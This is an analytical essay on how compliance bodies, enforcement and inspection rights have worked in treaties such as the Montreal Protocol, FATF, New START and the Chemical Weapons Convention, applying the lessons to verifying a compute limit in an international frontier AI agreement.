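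A dispute over the effect of International Monetary Fund (IMF) rules shows how much this selection problem can matter. Members that accept Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade, but each chooses when to accept. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that countries tended to accept only after removing their restrictions, so acceptance mainly identified countries that would have avoided restrictions anyway. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members, and that von Stein's statistical method relied on assumptions that were too strong. Their logic is sound, but researchers still have to separate the two effects,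 and every method of doing so relies on assumptions that are hard to check.

If only the most committed states join strict treaties, strong powers will look more effective than they are. But the same powers will look less effective than they are if governments insist on them mainly where they expect cheating.

### What a good compliance record proves

Chayes and Chayes had argued that states mostly comply with treaties and that help works better than penalties. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised the selection problem against them, because governments can keep a clean record by signing only treaties that are easy to keep. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals did any harm. She hears few mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which cut rehearsals by 75 per cent,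 and few at fifteen in a district that cut nothing, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play.

Downs and colleagues call the missing factor the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their argument is that deeper treaties need stronger punishments. Suppose a state gains G by cheating for one period, after which the other side suspends the treaty for T periods and the cheat loses L in each of them. If the state values a benefit next period at a fraction δ of the same benefit now, cheating does not pay as long as

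G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

In the paper's example, the discount factor δ is 0.95, and two countries each start with a 100 per cent tariff. Suspending the treaty for two periods deters a state whose gain from cheating is less than about 1.9 times its loss per period. Permanent suspension raises that limit to 19 times. A two-period suspension is enough to enforce a 5 per cent tariff cut. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, and beyond a cut of about 37 per cent even permanent suspension does not deter cheating.

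Downs and colleagues offer suggestive historical evidence. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 would have let the superpowers increase their total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what they already planned. Most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, so the 1987 text looks shallow, though the complete phase-out the parties agreed later was much more demanding. In trade, where the rules kept getting stricter, governments also made retaliation more automatic when they created the WTO.

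Their best example is oil pollution from ships. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater away from oil residue. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule was also much easier to check, because inspectors could see the tanks in port but could not watch ships in mid-ocean.

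None of this shows that an international body needs binding powers. Port authorities detained the ships, and Downs and colleagues also counted American trade threats as enforcement. They argued that violations should have consequences, whoever imposes them, and suspected that the most effective enforcement schemes are decentralised.

Downs and colleagues' argument for enforcement also has gaps. The START treaty cut US and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent with no enforcement provisions. They accept that START may be an exception, but note that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody knows how many weapons Moscow would have kept without the treaty. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They focus on enforcement partly because governments know how to use it, whereas nobody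 knows how to deliberately change another country's preferences.

### A synthesis of 224 studies

The largest attempt to measure what treaties achieve is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022). They pooled existing studies using the methods medical researchers use to combine drug trials. Steven Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only about 82 reported results in enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

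Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended, but that treaties in the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime affairs and security) had no measurable effect overall. In those five fields, treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

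This evidence is too weak to conclude that binding powers change what states do. Mathieu Poirier, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, describes enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. The category includes the threat of expulsion as well as fines, so the study cannot separate the effect of a binding ruling from the effect of losing something valuable. The study's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had also listed "naming and shaming" as an enforcement mechanism. In addition, states did not receive these mechanisms at random, and governments that agree to penalties may already care more about the result.

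Some of the findings cast doubt on the view that legal force is what matters. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Researchers found the largest effects when they measured from the date of signature, smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments think. The selection problem could also explain the pattern, if governments sign when they are already changing course.

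The averages are also a poor guide to how much a treaty achieved, because the team converted every result into a Z-score, a statistic that gets larger with more data as well as with a bigger effect. The treaty with the worst results was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with more child labour, but almost every state has joined it, so there are hardly any non-members for comparison. Poirier and Hoffman think repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, but political scientists who have looked for such rewards have mostly found none.

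The enforcement result is a reason not to assume that oversight is enough. Looking closely at individual regimes is a better way to find out what kind of consequence works and whether it has to come from a binding decision.

### The Montreal Protocol's compliance committee

Article 8 of the Montreal Protocol required the parties to approve procedures for determining non-compliance and for deciding how to treat parties that did not comply. In June 1990 they set up a temporary committee, which first met in Nairobi that December, and they made it permanent in 1992. The current rules are in *Annex II* (1998), published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), and run to only 16 paragraphs. Much of the committee's work therefore follows custom and precedent, according to UNEP's *Primer for Members* (2024), a guide for new members.

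The parties elect ten of their number to the committee for two-year terms, with a balance between regions. A case can begin in any of these ways:

- another party submits a complaint with supporting information
- the secretariat notices a problem in a country's data and does not get a satisfactory answer within three months
- a country reports that it cannot comply despite its best efforts.

The committee looks for the facts and likely causes of each case and aims for an "amicable solution". A party involved in a case cannot help write or adopt the recommendations on it, even if it has a seat on the committee. The recommendations go to the annual meeting of all the parties, which decides what to do.

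In 1992 the parties also adopted a list of possible measures, which a group of legal experts had drafted the previous November. It has three steps. The parties can offer help, such as money, technology and training; issue a caution; and finally suspend a country's rights under the protocol, including rights to trade and to receive funds, within the general law on suspending treaties. A caution usually ties help to the threat of suspension. The parties tell the country that it will keep receiving assistance while it keeps to its plan, but that if it does not, they may act to cut off its supply of the chemical.

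### Russia's missed deadline

The Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol in 1988 as an industrialised country. Russia took over its obligations just as its economy collapsed, and the 1992 adjustments then required it to stop producing and consuming CFCs and several other chemicals by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 Russia and four other countries in the region warned that they could not comply. Russia mattered most because, according to an expert panel cited in Werksman's *Compliance and Transition* (1996), it accounted for more than 60 per cent of the region's consumption and was the main supplier to at least 20 countries.

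That December the parties recommended international funding for Russia's phase-out and, over its objections, limited which parties it could export the chemicals to. Russia was too industrialised to qualify for the protocol's own fund, to which it already owed about $54 million, so it depended on the Global Environment Facility. That fund would pay a country in non-compliance only if the ozone committee and secretariat endorsed the project. Werksman notes that Russia never rejected the protocol's aims, which made a deal much easier to reach.

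Russia closed its production plants in December 2000, and in 2002 the parties recorded that it was back in compliance, about five years late. It is hard to say how much the committee contributed to this. According to a World Bank project document, Russian production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from a peak of 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 tonnes in 1998, and the collapse of Russian industry must explain a large part of that fall. The committee's contribution is easier to see in the closure of the last plants, because donors paid for it and much of their help required the committee's approval.

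The export limits could work without Russia accepting them as law, because its customers were also parties and could refuse the shipments. Donors, meanwhile, decided where their own money went. The restrictions had a practical effect even though the meeting's legal power to impose them on Russia remained open to argument.

### The ozone committee's later cases

Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, judged after six years that the committee had contributed significantly to the protocol's effectiveness. By 2025, UNEP's list of the committee's recommendations had reached number 1,070. One country's case can produce several entries over the years, and some entries concern only missing data, so the total is not a count of violations. In a typical case from 2025, Israel reported itself for exceeding its 2024 limit on the use of HCFCs, the chemicals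 that replaced CFCs in many products. The committee noted that Israel was preparing a plan of action to get back within the limit.

Most cases have ended with the country back within its limits. North Korea is an exception, but its case supports the argument for assistance. It fell out of compliance on HCFCs after UN sanctions blocked the projects meant to help it switch away from them.

The ozone problem was also unusually easy in some respects. Chemical companies developed substitutes and could profit from selling them, and American industry supported international controls before the 1987 negotiations finished. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes research that classes the problem as "benign" for the European Community, because its members wanted much the same thing. The committee's record shows that recommendations can work when money and trade support them.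 It is weaker evidence of what would happen if compliance meant giving up a technology that governments badly wanted.

### Blacklists without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force, which works without a treaty, is a harder test. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, and regional bodies extend its reviews to more than 200 countries and territories. Its standards are 40 recommendations.

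In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries compare a country's laws with each recommendation and then visit to see how well the system works. The members discuss and adopt the report. A country with enough poor ratings gets about a year to improve. If it fails, the task force agrees on an action plan with the country and adds the country to a public "grey list" of those under increased monitoring. The task force also keeps a blacklist, which has included Iran and North Korea for years, and asks all countries to apply extra checks or stronger measures to those on it. By 2024 the task force had publicly listed more than a hundred countries and territories and had removed most of them after reforms.

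Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that countries on the lists were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime in the way the standards recommend. She attributes this largely to banks and investors, who treat listing as a warning of risk and make it more expensive for the country to do business.

The finding is useful here because the duty was already binding. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council adopted a resolution ordering every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Many states still had no adequate law in 2010, when the task force introduced its present lists. The lists are not binding, but they got many of these states to legislate.

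The size of the financial penalty is less certain. Using data on 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated in an IMF working paper that grey-listing reduces capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. That is a very large effect, and some of it may come from the problems that got the countries listed. Matthew Collin and colleagues (2016) studied bank messages and found a more modest fall of up to 10 per cent in the number of payments that listed countries received. Some earlier research found no clear effect on capital flows. Morse's mechanism could work even if the largest estimate is wrong, because a government may pass a law when its banks only fear being cut off.

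Passing a law is also easier than catching criminals. In 2022 the task force reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many were still poor at using them. It does not know how much these changes have reduced money laundering.

The lists have had little influence on the United States. Its 2016 evaluation gave it the lowest rating for identifying companies' real owners, yet the task force did not grey-list it. Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners in 2021, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it in March 2025. Banks can stop dealing with a small listed economy, but few international banks could stop dealing with the United States, because they need dollars.

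### Reporting on torture

UN human rights committees cannot offer states money or market access. Parties to the Convention against Torture must report every four years to a committee of ten independent experts, which questions officials and publishes non-binding conclusions. Many governments report late, and the committee cannot penalise them.

Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons (2019) still found an effect in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* They compared states' reports to the committee with measures of how widespread torture was, and found that taking part in the process was associated with less torture. The improvement seems to build up over several rounds, with little effect from a single report. Each report gives people in the country an occasion to act. Human rights groups submit their own "shadow" reports, newspapers cover the hearings, and members of parliament cite the committee's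 conclusions when they propose new laws.

This finding may be compatible with that of Hoffman and colleagues, who found no benefit from oversight or transparency, because the two studies made different comparisons. Hoffman and colleagues compared treaties with and without oversight, while Creamer and Simmons compared states under the same treaty by how fully they took part. Oversight could help the states that use it and still do nothing for the average member.

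Selection remains a problem, because a government that is already reducing torture has less to hide and more reason to report. Creamer and Simmons tried to correct for this statistically, but no method can rule it out completely. The mechanism they describe also depends on journalists and campaigners who can work freely, so it is least useful in the countries where torture is worst.

### Binding judgments with little behind them

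The European Court of Human Rights comes closest to showing what legal force does on its own. Council of Europe members have a treaty obligation to carry out its judgments. The Court can order compensation, which governments usually pay, but if a government refuses to change its law or release a prisoner, the other members can do little except pressure it.

The record is mixed. Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten (2014) found that when the Court ruled against one country on the rights of gay and transgender people, other countries became more likely to change their own laws. A ruling can have this effect without any threat, because national judges can cite it and sympathetic governments can use it as a reason to act. But governments have yet to complete the reforms required by more than 40 per cent of the Court's leading judgments from the past decade. Turkey kept the philanthropist Osman Kavala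 in prison after the Court called for his release in 2019, and still did not free him after the Court ruled in 2022 that Turkey had violated its duty to comply.

### How far law and consequences can be separated

| Regime | Legal force | Material consequence | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol committee | Limits bind; committee only recommends | Aid, export restrictions, threat to supply | Most countries return to their limits, but no estimate isolates the committee's part |
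| Financial Action Task Force | None by treaty | Costlier banking and investment | Faster new laws; estimates for capital flows range from no clear effect to a fall of 7.6% of GDP |
| Reporting on torture | Duty to report; conclusions do not bind | None | Less torture where states take part repeatedly |
| European Court of Human Rights | Judgments bind | Compensation, but little else | Some legal change across Europe; over 40% of recent leading judgments incomplete |
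| Tanker equipment rules | Rules bind | Detention in port | Almost perfect compliance |

Review bodies do not seem to need binding powers to have a large effect, since neither the ozone committee nor the task force can make binding decisions. Consequences appear to matter more where a government must give up something it values to comply. Six countries suspended under the Kyoto Protocol corrected their emissions data for similar reasons. But researchers chose this handful of regimes partly because they are interesting, and the regimes' goals and the sacrifices they require differ too much for the table to support a precise comparison.

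Binding law still plays a part. Ports could detain tankers because a treaty set the standard for the tanks and let ports inspect foreign ships. The ozone parties could treat Russia as being in breach because the 1992 deadline bound it. The task force's lists also depend partly on law, since the European Union requires its banks to make extra checks on customers from countries on its own high-risk list, which largely follows the task force's. In all three cases binding rules imposed duties or allowed others to respond, but the judgement that a particular state had fallen short did not itself need to be binding.

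### What carries over to a compute limit

An AI agreement could probably use this combination of binding limits, non-binding findings and consequences that other governments or companies apply themselves. The task force's experience with the United States is a further sign that such consequences have little effect on a state that others depend on. The ozone record does not contradict this, because Russia in 1995 needed other countries' money.

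The tanker rules suggest choosing obligations that inspectors can check by looking at equipment. Counting the chips in a data centre is easier than reconstructing what they computed. But a chip, unlike a ballast tank, can do both permitted and forbidden work, so counting chips alone would not show that a party had complied.

A good early compliance record would be weak evidence that the agreement was working. If the parties set the limit above anything their developers planned to train, every party would comply without changing anything. A better measure would be how many planned training runs companies cancelled or made smaller. A review body could estimate this if companies had to register their plans in advance.

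The evidence applies least to the case that worries Scher and colleagues, in which a single violation does irreversible harm. It comes from violations that could continue for years and still be worth correcting. Russia took five years to return to compliance, countries often spend two years or more on the grey list, and reporting on torture seems to help only over several four-year rounds.

The formula from Downs and colleagues shows why a longer punishment would not solve this. Such punishment deters a state by taking away the treaty's benefits after the state has cheated. A government that believed one forbidden training run would give it a permanent lead might expect to lose nothing when the others suspended the treaty. L would then be close to zero, and no value of T would make up for it. Suppliers would have to withhold chips or cloud services before the run finished, which they could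 do only if inspectors found the run in time.

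## How the choice of clause would work in a frontier AI agreement

How soon inspectors can look for a forbidden training run depends largely on what the treaty lets them do without further agreement. Most of the precedents come from fields where a few months' delay did little harm. AI differs from those fields in its speed, the secrecy of developers and governments, the role of private companies, and the small number of states that matter. These differences don't settle which clause is best, but each strengthens some of the arguments.

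### What is different about AI

Changing a treaty usually takes longer than the fastest frontier data centre projects. The fastest construction so far took about four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). The shortest planned construction time for a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, is 12 months.

| Change | Time to take effect | Four-month data centres a builder could finish meanwhile, one after another |
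|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, two parties (1987 to 1988) | 6 months from signature | 1 |
| New START, two parties (2010 to 2011) | 10 months from signature | 2 |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | At least 12 months from proposal | 3 |
| Ship security rules, by tacit acceptance (2002 to 2004) | 19 months from adoption | 4 |
| Kyoto Protocol amendment (2012 to 2020) | 8 years from adoption | 24 |
| Espoo Convention amendment (2004 to 2017) | 13 years from adoption | 40 |
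| Basel Convention export ban (1995 to 2019) | 24 years from adoption | More than 70 |

Four months is a record, and a company also has to obtain the chips and then train the model. The two nuclear treaties were quick partly because they needed only two ratifications. Still, an ordinary amendment among many states would probably take effect several generations of AI models too late.

This strengthens the case for letting the parties act by decision, since a meeting can create a committee or clarify a counting rule on the day it votes. Supporters of express powers reply that a treaty can itself contain fast procedures. For example, IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* explains that, under the chemical weapons treaty, the Executive Council's deliberations must not delay a challenge inspection. A committee that the parties created in a day would still have to ask permission to enter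 a data centre. Speed is therefore a better argument for changing numbers and methods by decision than for gaining access that way.

Inspection powers should be spelled out in the agreement because data centres hold secrets, and before they ratify, governments will want to know what inspectors may see. A data centre may hold a company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use), its training code, its customers' data and sometimes military work. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a developer planning a large training run to show international staff all its training code and data, under supervision and with a log of who looked at what. Inspectors could not take storage devices away. Military and intelligence data centres could have less intrusive monitoring, though Scher and colleagues concede that other parties may think this unfair.

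A good argument for later decisions is that many of the tools for checking AI systems without exposing secrets do not exist yet, so a treaty that described today's methods in detail could soon be out of date. The two views are compatible if the treaty grants the right of access and leaves the methods to an annex that the parties can change. Supporters of non-binding review would add that governments show more to a reviewer who cannot penalise them. That may be true of test results, but it is less convincing for model weights, because a reviewer without powers can leak them just as easily.

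Governments also depend on private companies for information about training runs. Lee and Hedlin pointed out in October, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Chinese regulators have wide authority over companies, but several agencies share the job, and many of the most experienced technical experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models.

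These gaps strengthen the case for a body that helps governments comply. They also weaken the assumption that a breach by the United States or China would be deliberate, since either government might not know what a company was doing. Supporters of binding powers conclude instead that an international body cannot rely on reports from a government that doesn't know what its companies are doing. On either view, the treaty would have to require each party to pass laws that apply to its companies.

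The small number of important states strengthens the case for vetoes or purely advisory review, since neither the United States nor China is likely to accept being outvoted on a technology it considers vital. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a year-long procedure could outlast it. But other states control parts of the supply chain, and a body that worked with chip suppliers would have some influence over countries that could ignore its votes. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join a treaty that included China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements, under which Taiwan stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

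### A suspected run at three times the limit

Suppose an agreement with thirty parties sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, the figure in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An employee tells country A's embassy that a company in country B has started a run that will use three times as much. The company has chips equivalent to 2,000 Nvidia H100s, the unit the draft uses. If they work at half their maximum speed, the run will take about 35 days. It would take a week with 10,000 chips and about 12 years with 16, the most that the draft allows outside monitored sites.

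The tip arrives on day 5, which leaves 30 days to stop the run. What happens next depends on which of four designs the parties chose.

| | No body | Committee created by decision | Enabling clause, procedures not yet agreed | Council with express powers and reverse voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand information | Country A can ask, but B need not answer | The committee, within B's existing duty to report | Country A can ask, but B need not answer | The council's staff, and B must answer within five days |
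| Who makes the finding | Each government for itself | The committee, in an advisory opinion | Each government for itself | Inspectors, subject to the council |
| Vote | None | Consensus, or three quarters if that fails | Usually consensus, to create the procedure | The finding stands unless three quarters reject it |
| What B must do | Keep to the limit | Keep to the limit and consider the committee's advice | Keep to the limit and help to agree procedures | Admit inspectors within 24 hours and pause the run |
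| What others may do | Withhold chips, take countermeasures or suspend the treaty | Take those measures and cite the committee's opinion | Withhold chips, take countermeasures or suspend the treaty | Take those measures and apply the penalties in the treaty |
| Likely delay | Three months' notice to suspend, and possibly years to settle the facts | 3 to 12 months | 18 months to 15 years | 36 hours to enter, 10 days to a finding |

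Without a compliance or review body, country B can deny the accusation. Satellite pictures may show a building that uses a lot of power, but not what its chips are computing. Country A would have to reveal something about its source to convince other governments, and that could put the employee in danger. Country A could stop selling chips to B at once if no trade agreement prevented this. But if it gave the usual three months' notice before suspending the treaty, the company would finish its model two months before the notice ran out.

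A committee created by decision could formally put the question to B and compare B's reports with satellite images and chip sales. If it met every three to five months, like the Paris Agreement's committee, the run would probably be over before members discussed it. The parties could easily shorten this delay by letting the chair call an urgent meeting by video. The committee's opinion would matter most to countries without intelligence of their own, such as a chip supplier that did not want to rely on A's word.

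If the agreement had an enabling clause but the parties had not yet settled the procedure under it, country B would help negotiate the procedure used to judge its own compliance, and could delay its adoption alone if the conference decided by consensus. The parties could appoint a special panel for this case, but the panel would need B's consent to enter the country.

An expressly empowered council could act much sooner. A possible timetable, which borrows some of its deadlines from the chemical weapons treaty, would be:

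1. Country A files a request that names the site and the suspected breach.
2. After 12 hours, the council loses its chance to stop the inspection. Stopping it would have taken three quarters of the members, with A and B not voting.
3. After 36 hours, B must have let the inspectors in, and the run pauses.
4. On day 5 after the request, the inspectors finish. They have had 84 hours on site, the maximum in the chemical weapons treaty.
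5. On day 8, they report.
6. On day 10, their finding becomes final unless three quarters of the council reject it.

Under another, gentler procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party can ask the Executive Council to clarify a doubtful situation. If the answer does not satisfy that party within 60 days, which is longer than the whole training run in this example, it can ask for a special session of all the parties. It can ask sooner if it thinks the matter is urgent.

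When the run pauses, it has used only a little over half of the permitted computation, and it would not pass 10²⁴ operations until about day 12 of the run. If the treaty bans only runs that have exceeded the limit, country B has not yet broken that rule. Under a treaty with a single high limit, inspectors could therefore have to wait for the violation to happen. The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses this by also requiring developers to get approval before starting any run above 10²² operations. Country B would have been in breach of that requirement from the start.

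Parties could also abuse an automatic pause, because each request could halt a rival company's run for about eight and a half days even if the run was legal. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. If each request triggered a pause, 20 unfounded requests aimed at one company could halt its runs for a total of 170 days. A sensible treaty would allow far fewer pauses than inspections, or require the accuser to pay for the time lost to a baseless claim.

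Country B might still refuse to open the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the parties could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a breach. Other governments could then respond without proving what the chips had computed.

If the training run finishes before anyone intervenes, the dispute shifts to the trained model. Scher and colleagues list remedies that include extra monitoring, giving up AI hardware and sanctions. Their list is open-ended, but it does not mention deleting the model or locking it away. It is odd to leave room for dispute over whether those two remedies are allowed, since a developer can copy a model in minutes.

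### Illustrative wording

The wording below is illustrative and much shorter than real treaty text. The last column gives the probable answer if the treaty has only general language about reviewing implementation.

| Power | Illustrative wording | Could a later decision do this instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Create a committee | The Conference may establish committees to review the Parties' reports. | Yes |
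| Demand information | A Party shall give the Secretariat the records listed in Annex 1 within five days of a request. | Only for records that the treaty already requires |
| Inspect | A Party shall admit inspectors to any site named in a request within 24 hours of the Council's deadline for objections. | No |
| Limit the veto | An inspection proceeds unless three quarters of the Council vote against it within 12 hours. The Parties concerned shall not vote. | No, if the inspected Party has not consented |
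| Pause a run | A Party shall ensure that a training run under inspection stops until the Council has dealt with the inspectors' report, for up to ten days. | No |
| Make a finding | The inspectors' finding becomes final after 48 hours unless three quarters of the Council reject it. | Only as an advisory opinion |
| Set a remedy | The Party shall ensure that the developer ends the run and places the model in sealed storage under international supervision. | Only as a recommendation |
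| Let others respond | While a finding stands, no Party shall supply AI chips or computing services to the developer. | Only as a recommendation |
| Avoid a gap | If the Conference has not adopted procedures within one year, those in Annex 2 apply. | No |

Much of the effect of these clauses depends on a few words. "Any site" includes secret data centres, which "any declared site" would leave out. "Shall ensure" makes the government responsible for what the company does, so the government needs a domestic law in place before the first inspection. The supply clause names the developer rather than the country. Suppliers might accept that more easily, but it would let country B move the work to another company.

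### What inspectors would need to see

A right to enter is of little use if inspectors cannot tell what the chips were used for. Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm both that declared computing was what the operator claimed and that nobody was using chips or data centres without declaring them. They describe six largely independent ways of checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes physical inspection and limits on connections.

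| Method | Access the treaty would have to grant | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Entry to data centres, repeatedly | Available now |
| Limiting connections between groups of chips | Entry, and the right to change and seal network cables | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Security features inside chips that record their activity | Vetting of chip designs, and possibly replacement of old chips | Serious unsolved problems |
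| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | The right to attach equipment and analyse what it collects | Needs development, but may fit existing chips |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | The right to install sensors, and a trusted place to repeat some of the work | Needs development, but may fit existing chips |
| Whistleblowers | Safe channels and protection from retaliation | Available soon, with uncertain results |
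| Interviews with staff | The right to question employees | Available soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | A promise not to interfere with satellites and similar means | Available now, but hard for third countries to check |

Limits on connections work because chips exchange far more data during training than when answering users' questions. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to everything else. Inspectors would need physical access to set this up, but they would not have to see any code, which makes this method attractive for sites with secrets.

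Another approach is to account for enough of a data centre's computing time to show that too little remains for a forbidden run. In a 30-day month, a centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 300,000 chip-days available. At half speed, a run that just reaches 10²⁴ operations needs about 23,000 chip-days, so the operator would have to account for more than 92 per cent of the month's computing before inspectors could rule out a breach. A company that spread the run over a year could hide it in an unexplained gap of less than 1 per cent of the year's computing. A company could also divide a run between several sites, so inspectors would have to compare records across all of them.

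Inspectors could check the records by repeating part of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code or the model. No such centre exists for rival powers, and Scher and Thiergart call it a "tall order". They think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for immature technology.

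If governments signed a treaty soon, they would need to grant very intrusive access, because people would have to do work that devices might do later. If they waited for better devices, dangerous systems might arrive first. The treaty could grant broad physical access at the start and let the parties replace it, by decision, with less intrusive methods that worked as well. Governments are much less likely to challenge a decision that reduces what inspectors can see than one that expands it.

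### An agreement between two states

The United States and China might prefer to verify each other's compliance themselves. The INF Treaty and New START, which limited long-range American and Russian nuclear weapons from 2011, both worked this way. Neither treaty had an international inspectorate or a judge. Each government inspected the other's sites and reached its own conclusions. Each treaty had a joint commission that handled questions about compliance and practical arrangements, but it could act only if both sides agreed.

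The inspections were intrusive despite this modest structure. For 13 years under the INF Treaty, American inspectors kept permanent watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. New START let each side make up to 18 inspections a year. Its commission could also agree to change technical details in the treaty's protocol without a formal amendment, as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations.

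The commissions were weak when relations broke down. The INF commission did not meet between 2003 and 2016, even though the United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty. Under New START, Russia stopped inspections of its sites in August 2022 and postponed a commission meeting that November. In February 2023 it accused the United States of not complying and suspended its own participation in the treaty. The commission had no way to make Russia attend, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

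Voting is of little use in a body with two members. If decisions require consensus, each member can block an inspection of itself. Under reverse consensus, an inspection goes ahead unless both object, so either member can obtain one alone. New START achieved the same result without a vote by giving each side the right to a fixed number of inspections. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a similar number, 20 a year, but requires American and Chinese agreement for each one. Dropping that requirement would improve verification between the two countries more than giving the council any new power.

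A fixed quota would still need careful negotiation. If one country had fewer data centres than the other, the same number of visits would cover a larger share of them. Both countries would also have to decide whether visits could include undeclared sites, which New START inspections did not.

Each government would still make the finding itself, as it would with no body. Scher and colleagues mention a drastic remedy that would not depend on agreement, a built-in switch with which each country could permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. Neither military seems likely to accept that. Finke assumes that no such device exists and that a country that violated the agreement would mainly suffer damage to its reputation. If so, the agreement would depend on both countries valuing it enough to stay.

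The United States might also have less left to withhold. Its November chip restrictions already cover remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A chip ban cannot punish a violation if it already applies to a country that complies. For the threat of a ban to work, the United States would have to relax some restrictions when the agreement began and be able to restore them quickly.

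A treaty between the United States and China does not look close. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Lee and Hedlin also expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. Until then, the planned channel for AI incidents could do some of a joint commission's work, once the two governments agree on how to use it.

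### Raising and lowering the limit

A body that checks compliance takes the limit as given, but someone also has to decide whether the limit is still right. Finke, who is mainly interested in when governments could safely raise it, found that none of the comparable treaties he surveyed set criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They had rules for a country that wanted to leave, but none for recognising that the danger had passed.

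Finke considers several possible conditions for raising a compute limit:

- Expert agreement that AI is safe enough. This addresses the actual risk, but a government may disagree with the experts or weigh the dangers differently.
- A fixed date. Everyone can verify it, but it may have nothing to do with the risk, and developers can prepare to race as soon as it arrives.
- A period without AI-related incidents. This is fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident, and safety with small systems does not prove that larger ones are safe.
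- The creation of a joint international project to develop AI. This might end the race between companies, but it would require a degree of cooperation that may have no precedent.

Finke concludes that negotiators should leave the conditions for raising the limit until after the agreement begins. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out these conditions. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the parties would then have to agree to them. If the parties could not, they could agree to extend the agreement by two years or end it. He compares this to the 1985 ozone convention, which postponed specific controls until governments knew more, but in his version the controls apply from the beginning and only the conditions for relaxing them come later.

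This is an enabling clause with a deadline, and the deadline favours governments that want the limit to end. Conditions and extensions both need unanimous consent, so a government that wanted to train larger systems could refuse both and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke wants the parties to keep the final say because some will worry more about AI than others, and conditions set by the organisation alone might be too strict or too lax. He suggests that consent from a chosen group of parties might be enough if unanimity seemed unlikely. Another solution would be to extend the agreement automatically for two years unless three quarters of the parties voted against it. Governments would find that harder to accept, since they could not be sure of leaving on the original date.

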